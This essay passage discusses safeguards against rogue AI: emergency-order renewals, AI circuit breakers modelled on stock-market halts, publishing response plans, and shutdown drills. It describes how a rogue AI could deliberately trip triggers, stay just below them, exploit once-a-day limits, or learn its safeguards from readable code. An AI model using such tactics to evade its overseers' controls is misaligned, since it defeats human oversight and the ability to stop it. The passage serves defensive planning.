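Officials could abuse powers they hold permanently. American presidents have kept secret draft orders for emergencies since the 1950s, and some early drafts would have authorised the detention of people the government considered dangerous. An expiry date gives limited protection if officials can simply renew the order. In May 2025 the US Energy Department ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open for 90 days just before it was due to close, and it renewed the order twice that year. A better safeguard would be to make renewing an order harder than issuing it, for example by requiring a judge's approval.

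An AI could also set off automatic triggers on purpose or stay just below them. The market rules have a small weakness here, because the 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. If an AI circuit breaker had the same limit, anyone who set it off could act for the rest of the day without triggering it again. Traders' calm behaviour in March 2020 gives little reassurance, since few of them were trying to defeat the halts. Defenders can limit the damage by automating only measures that can be repeated with little disruption, and by leaving broad cutoffs to people who can check other evidence.

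Publishing a response plan would tell an adversary what to expect, but outsiders can't find mistakes in a secret plan, and it deters nobody. Carlucci and colleagues propose publishing summary figures on how well safeguards work and giving the full details to an auditor in confidence. Defenders should still assume that a rogue AI may know a good deal about their safeguards. In the typical company that Carlucci and colleagues describe, coding agents can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards, so contact lists and exact triggers are safer kept on paper.

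Exercises may predict crisis behaviour poorly. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario knew that nobody would really lose power or go to war because of their advice, and Smith and colleagues asked them only for recommendations, not a working shutdown. An exercise can still reveal a wrong phone number or a missing legal power. Companies could learn more from practical drills. A developer could pick one of its models without warning and time how long staff took to find and stop every running copy, a task that took OpenAI ten days in July.
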